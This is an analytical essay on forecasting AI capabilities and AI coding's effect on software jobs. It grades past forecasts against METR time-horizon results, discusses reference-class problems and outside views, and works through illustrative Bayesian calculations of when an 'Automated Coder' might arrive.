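*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in November results from Kinniment and colleagues, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If this refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, the horizon was about 40 hours, the top of the 15-to-40-hour range Cotra considered likely in January. Her original median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and with a few weeks of the year left, her revised guess looks too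 high by a factor of at least 2.5.

Both grades are uncertain, because the 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered could put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Cotra's January median falls inside that range, and her March guess falls just outside it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of international experts, projected slower progress. It suggested that if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. These lengths were for an 80% success rate, so they aren't directly comparable with Cotra's. On the example curve used earlier for METR's method, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would put the 80% horizon at roughly eight hours now.

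By that rough conversion, AI has already reached several hours. Reaching three working days would take another 1.6 doublings, which is about six months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and eleven if it is 7. The projection for 2030 would then be met in 2027, though only for the kind of task METR uses. The previous edition also became outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts had to publish two updates within a year because AI was advancing too fast for their annual schedule.

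### Surveys and models have moved earlier

Forecasts of AGI have no outcome to check yet, but their revisions contain some information. Sarma and colleagues describe how several kinds moved:

| Method | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Same surveys: full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
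| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Cotra's model based on the computing power of the brain | About 2050 (in 2020) | Around 2030 (others' updates with newer data) |

A year without AGI should by itself push a forecast later, as it does in Davidson's formula. Forecasters moved these dates earlier because progress was faster than they expected. If they had already allowed fully for the chance of fast progress, nobody could have predicted the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that their original dates were too late, though it doesn't show that the new ones are right.

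Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than independent confirmation would, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers had all seen the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues also complain in their review that single teams build the influential forecasting models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them.

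The wording of the question still changes forecasts more than any of these revisions did. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Of the forecasts that one can grade at least provisionally, more were too slow than too fast:

| Forecast | Probability given | Result | Error |
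|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament (2022): gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Amodei (March 2025): AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | None | About 50% at Anthropic after seven months | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025): 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | None | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025): OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | None | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
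| Expert panel (2025): AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | Solved in 2026 | Probably too slow |
| Cotra (January 2026): 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | 50% for at least this | About 40 hours in November | Probably too slow |
| Cotra (March 2026): horizon over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | None | About 40 hours in November | Too fast so far |
| AI Futures Project (August 2026): AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | Under 4% | METR's estimates imply that it did | Probably too slow |

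The forecasts were too slow partly because the trends became steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI's abilities and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not yet used. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who had extended a straight line through the earlier data would have predicted too little progress.

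The forecasts that overestimated the speed of progress mostly came from people who already expected rapid change, and two of the three covered only a few months. Amodei also runs a company that gains from excitement about AI, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't explain the SWE-bench error, which the survey's respondents also made.

The table is also a biased sample, because people write about forecasts that surprised them and are less likely to write an article about a prediction that was roughly right.

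### Base rates or trends?

The tournament offers the broadest comparison between methods. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

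This supports trend extrapolation in general, but most of the 38 questions were not about AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI scores on mathematics tests.

Superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, did worse than the experts on AI. This is some evidence against relying on base rates in a fast-moving field, but it is indirect because the scores don't show how anyone arrived at a forecast. The same caution also served the superforecasters better on hydrogen and carbon capture.

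Forecasts that extend METR's trend also depend on which doubling time the forecaster chooses. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a forecaster who used the seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 16 hours a year later. A four-month doubling time gives 40 hours, which matches METR's result almost exactly. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and methods, which lowered its estimates for GPT-4 by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. With an 89-day doubling time, the same forecast comes to 86 hours.

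These comparisons rest on very few independent cases. Several of the forecasts use METR's horizon, Kokotajlo and Lifland contributed to three of the eight in the table, and all eight concern one family of technology over four years. They amount to perhaps three separate tests: the forecasts made before ChatGPT, those of 2025, and those of 2026. Even if all three had erred in the same direction, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

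## Which past cases should AI coding be compared with, and what probability follows?

To find a base rate for AI coding, a forecaster first has to choose which class of past cases to compare it with. AI coding is a heralded technology, a tool for automating programming, part of a long series of improvements in computing, and probably a general-purpose technology like electricity. These classes have very different records, and the forecaster can't tell from the records which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

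The 19th-century logician John Venn illustrated the reference class problem with an invented patient. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct and both apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but they support opposite decisions about whether a doctor should send him there. A count of English people with tuberculosis would resolve the conflict, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. The narrowest class for AI coding contains only AI coding, and its outcome isn't known yet.

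| Class | Its record | What it suggests about AI coding |
|---|---|---|
| Heralded technologies | 5% of the medical promises reached licensed use, while perhaps 20–70% of Gartner's technologies spread | Anything from a long shot to a fair bet |
| Tools for automating programming | None of eight made programmers unnecessary | AI takes over more of the work and programmers remain |
| Measured trends in computing | About 80% of the computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* were accurate | AI's abilities keep improving |
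| General-purpose technologies | Electric motors took about forty years to raise factory productivity much | Large effects, decades later |

These answers conflict less than they appear to, because someone could expect both that AI's abilities will keep improving and that its economic effects will take decades. But they still conflict over whether AI will make engineers dispensable by a particular date.

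### The case for ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers first develop a method, then companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage.

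The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine (IMF 2025). At first, steam-powered industries were a small part of the economy, and firms had to move their workers into factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change therefore doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason for readers to change their minds about the argument. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Their argument is useful for forecasting what employers will do, but of little use for predicting METR's next time horizon.

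Software is a good test of their view because AI is especially capable there and few regulations slow its adoption. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses execution, and that better models alone won't automate the other two parts.

They also examined software layoffs that companies or journalists had attributed to AI, and found another explanation in every case. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies reporting mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May 2026, only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off in that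 period.

Companies may have reasons to leave the box blank. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, which a layoff notice would not record. The filings are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass layoffs, but they can't rule out an effect on young people looking for their first job.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides stronger evidence on output. Chen and Stratton studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which let them separate the tools' effect from industry-wide changes. Programmers' coding productivity rose without matching changes in the companies' software output or employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more comments and revisions.

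This result fits the comparison with electric motors, but it doesn't show how long the reorganisation will take. A software company could hand much of its code review to AI as soon as it trusted the results, without waiting for its buildings to wear out.

Some critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word differently, for technologies whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*

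Narayanan considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. An Automated Coder would be a large step toward AI that improves itself, so this exception may cover the event that the AI Futures Project is trying to date. He adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which could be true even if a company had an Automated Coder.

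### Is there a precedent for machines that do mental work?

Others think AI has no close precedent. Earlier programming tools carried out decisions a person had already made, while an AI agent can investigate a bug, choose a fix and test it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that treating AI as merely a new tool is a serious mistake, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

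Machines have taken over mental work before. Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for an observatory or an engineering office, and electronic machines eliminated the occupation. But arithmetic is a narrow skill, and some human computers became programmers. An AI that could learn most office work would leave displaced workers fewer jobs to move to.

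If AI really has no precedent, history provides less evidence for or against rapid automation, so forecasters have to rely more on measurements and on arguments about how AI works. The lack of precedent doesn't by itself make rapid automation likely.

Another option is to narrow the reference class to heralded technologies that already work, which have a better record than heralded technologies in general. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds that AI resembles earlier bubbles in its inflated valuations, but differs from them in its demonstrated abilities and the large revenues of leading companies. The demonstrated abilities put AI coding in the narrower class. The revenue is less distinctive, since the railways of the 19th-century mania also had paying customers.

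### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over AI is mostly about the history of technological change and only partly about AI itself. On one side are "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and on the other are sceptics. Fisher and Severini think that both sides depend on answers to three questions that science can't settle:

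- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, disagree on the last question. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis thinks the same kind of data follow S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off.

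An S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential early on. If an S-curve levels off at a ceiling *L*, then at level *x* it grows at the exponential rate multiplied by 1 − *x*/*L*. Suppose METR's time horizon, now about 40 hours, can never exceed 800 hours. It would then be at 5% of its ceiling and growing at 95% of the exponential rate, so it would double in about 3.8 months instead of 3.6. That difference is too small to detect in METR's data. Yet on this curve AI would never reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year.

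Both kinds of curve have misled people. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

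They conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. That seems fair for a claim about the whole future of society, but a claim about coding with a fixed date requires much less. An AI company can prefer its AI to its engineers without deciding whether the AI is truly intelligent, and progress only has to continue until that date.

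In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This also weakens one sceptical argument, the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that AI trained on human work could do better than humans.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether AI has a reference class. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough. He thought an outside view needed cases that were nearly independent draws from the same distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what they want to conclude. Hanson (2005), under the same title, replied that comparisons could be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He suggested looking at other times someone had predicted a supposedly unprecedented event.

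Hanson's suggestion cleverly turns the claim of uniqueness into a reference class, but that class's success rate would depend heavily on who compiled the list. The class would include both failed prophecies of the end of the world and the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which came twelve years before the first atomic bomb.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI at greater length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a different class of past cases. One blogger had compared belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said those beliefs had never come true. Hanson preferred to compare it with great accelerations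 in growth. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago.

Hanson also compared AI with its own past. According to AI Impacts, he thought the AI boom looked like earlier ones from an outside view, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. So even one person can use two reference classes that support different forecasts, since earlier AI booms ended in disappointment while the great accelerations brought sweeping change with little warning.

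Yudkowsky's condition seems too strict. Farmer and Lafond's single formula described forecast errors fairly well for technologies as different as transistors and beer. But they had thousands of test forecasts, while Hanson had four accelerations. Yudkowsky's warning about choosing a reference class to fit a conclusion is much harder to answer with so few cases.

### Kokotajlo's "Taboo 'Outside View'"

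The term "outside view" is itself ambiguous. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people use it for, including reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appeared on both. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

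His main complaint was that people use the good reputation of reference classes to defend methods with less evidence behind them. For example, comparison classes succeeded in the Good Judgment Project, but that doesn't make a feeling that AI sounds too strange any more reliable. He recommended that people stop using both terms and name the method they mean.

One reviewer thought this went too far, because people misuse many useful words, and suggested asking what someone means by "outside view" instead of banning the term. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Another reader defended the distinction as one between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. A reader of *Model combination and adjustment* discussed the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

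The term "outside view" can cause confusion in forecasts of AI coding. A sceptic can say that the outside view is against the Automated Coder, meaning the history of programming tools, while an enthusiast can say that it favours the Automated Coder, meaning the trend in time horizons. Both uses of the term are common, so the two could argue for a long time before noticing that they meant different things.

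### How can people avoid choosing the class that suits them?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff used many reference classes to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. Even within the single class of major inventions, the chance that an invention proves transformative ranged from 1.25% to 17.8%.

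For inventions he used a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is

(*s* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1)

With no successes among the eight promises to automate programming, this gives 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 6%. If only three of them promised to make programmers unnecessary, it gives 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. Removing five failures from the list more than doubles the probability, so a forecaster could easily influence the result by deciding what counts as a promise.

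Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates roughly indicates the reasonable range. The spread also shows which comparison a person needs to reach an extreme conclusion. For example, those most worried about AI have to rely on what humans did to other animals. He treats the classes as a starting point for discussion, which answers the complaint that people use them to shut down debate.

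Forecasters can also reduce bias by writing down which cases qualify, what counts as success and by when, before looking up the outcomes. This helps less when they already know how the famous cases ended, so it would be better for people who disagree to write the rules together. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined people who expect superintelligence soon in similar efforts to agree on indicators that could help decide between their views.

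A forecaster can also weight each reference class by its past accuracy. Suppose three equally weighted classes implied probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40% for an earlier event. If the event happened, Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 4%, 19% and 77%. If it didn't, they become about 40%, 36% and 24%. An unexpected success therefore changes the weights much more than an expected failure does.

AI coding has few earlier events against which to test reference classes. The forecasts made since 2022 amount to perhaps three separate tests, mostly of what AI can do. Doing well on those tests doesn't justify giving a class more weight in a forecast of employment. Without a longer record, people choose weights by intuition, as Freitas-Groff partly did. Kokotajlo had criticised this practice, pointing out that the forecasting tournaments did not show that an intuitive average of inside and outside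 views works well.

### An illustrative calculation

Consider the claim that the Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028. The three priors here are only illustrations, though each has a rough rationale:

- **2% from programming tools.** IBM's FORTRAN report appeared in 1954. If 1954 to 2026 counts as 73 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives 2.6% for the next two years, and Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 1.6%.
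- **10% from heralded technologies.** This assumes that one in ten of those that already work goes on to meet an equally demanding claim on time. Nobody has made that count.
- **40% from measured trends.** In Mullins's study, 49% of forecasts from such trends succeeded. The prior is lower because nobody knows what measurement corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Suppose that the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Each prior's odds are then multiplied by ten:

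| Class | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tools | 2% | 2:98 | 20:98 | 17% |
| Heralded technologies | 10% | 10:90 | 100:90 | 53% |
| Measured trends | 40% | 40:60 | 400:60 | 87% |

The same evidence can leave one forecaster doubtful and another nearly convinced if they start from different probabilities. A forecaster who starts at 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach 50%, while one who starts at 40% needs a ratio of only 1.5. Real forecasters also fall on both sides of 50% for an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was before then and Lifland's was after.

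The result also depends on whether the forecaster averages before or after updating on the evidence. Averaging the three final probabilities gives 52%, while averaging the priors first gives 17%, which the evidence raises to 68%. If the forecaster thinks one of the three classes is the right guide but has no idea which, 68% is correct, because the evidence also raises the probability that the right class is one that made the evidence more likely.

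For a likelihood ratio of ten, if the evidence would have appeared by now in 90% of the futures where the claim is true, it can have appeared in only 9% of the others. AI's large share of the code at Anthropic falls far short of that ratio on its own. A forecaster might expect such a share in 95% of the futures with an Automated Coder by 2028 and in half of those without one, which gives a ratio of 1.9.

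A bigger difficulty is that the claim is also false if the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. Suppose a forecaster starts with these beliefs:

| When the Automated Coder arrives | Prior | Chance of the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Later or never | 60% | 5% | 10% |

The evidence is eighteen times more likely if automation comes by 2028 than if it comes after 2035 or never. But it is only about four times more likely than if automation does not come by 2028, so the 10% prior rises to 30% instead of 53%. Evidence that automation is coming fairly soon can leave its exact date very uncertain.

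Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. If the 40% prior comes from METR's time horizons, the same horizons can't also justify the factor of ten. The forecaster should update only on new evidence. If METR's assessment of Anthropic doubled the odds, for example, the probability would rise from 40% to 57%, not to the 87% that a factor of ten would give.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice when they use heralded technologies as the reference class. If the class includes only technologies that already work, the prior already accounts for AI coding having a working product, so that fact can't raise the probability again. Forecasters also can't multiply the likelihood ratios for time horizons, the share of AI-written code and staff surveys as if they were independent, because a single improved model can raise all three.

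### Where do base rates still matter?

Anthropic counts how much of its code AI writes, so base rates are no longer needed to tell whether AI writes most of it. Other companies could do the same. For the industry as a whole, the history of adoption may still help until someone makes a reliable count.

Measurements have also replaced base rates for long tasks, at least those that a program can check and that take people up to about a week. For tasks that take longer than that, forecasters have to extend the measured trend, and the past errors of such forecasts show how much uncertainty to allow. For work that people have to judge, there is less trend data to extend, and the experience of radiology is still a useful warning.

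The direct evidence on how much AI speeds up engineers is poor, because staff surveys probably exaggerate the gain and the latest trial probably understates it. Better experiments would be more useful than a longer list of past technologies.

Base rates matter most for the question of whether engineers will become dispensable, because no company is known to have reached that point. The choice of reference class also makes the largest difference on this question, with probabilities ranging from 17% to 87%.

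The histories of programming tools and general-purpose technologies both suggest that employment will change gradually, and the number of programmers usually grew as their tools improved. The weak job market for young developers is a reason to be less confident that this will continue. The earlier tools also still needed engineers, so a forecast of jobs has to allow for the possibility that AI won't.

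Suppose employment of software developers has a 60% chance of falling by 2035 if the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance otherwise. Someone who gives the Automated Coder a 17% chance of arriving by then should put the chance of a fall at 0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 27%. Someone who gives it an 87% chance should put the chance of a fall at about 55%. With these invented figures, a 70-point disagreement about the Automated Coder leads to a disagreement of only about 28 points about jobs.
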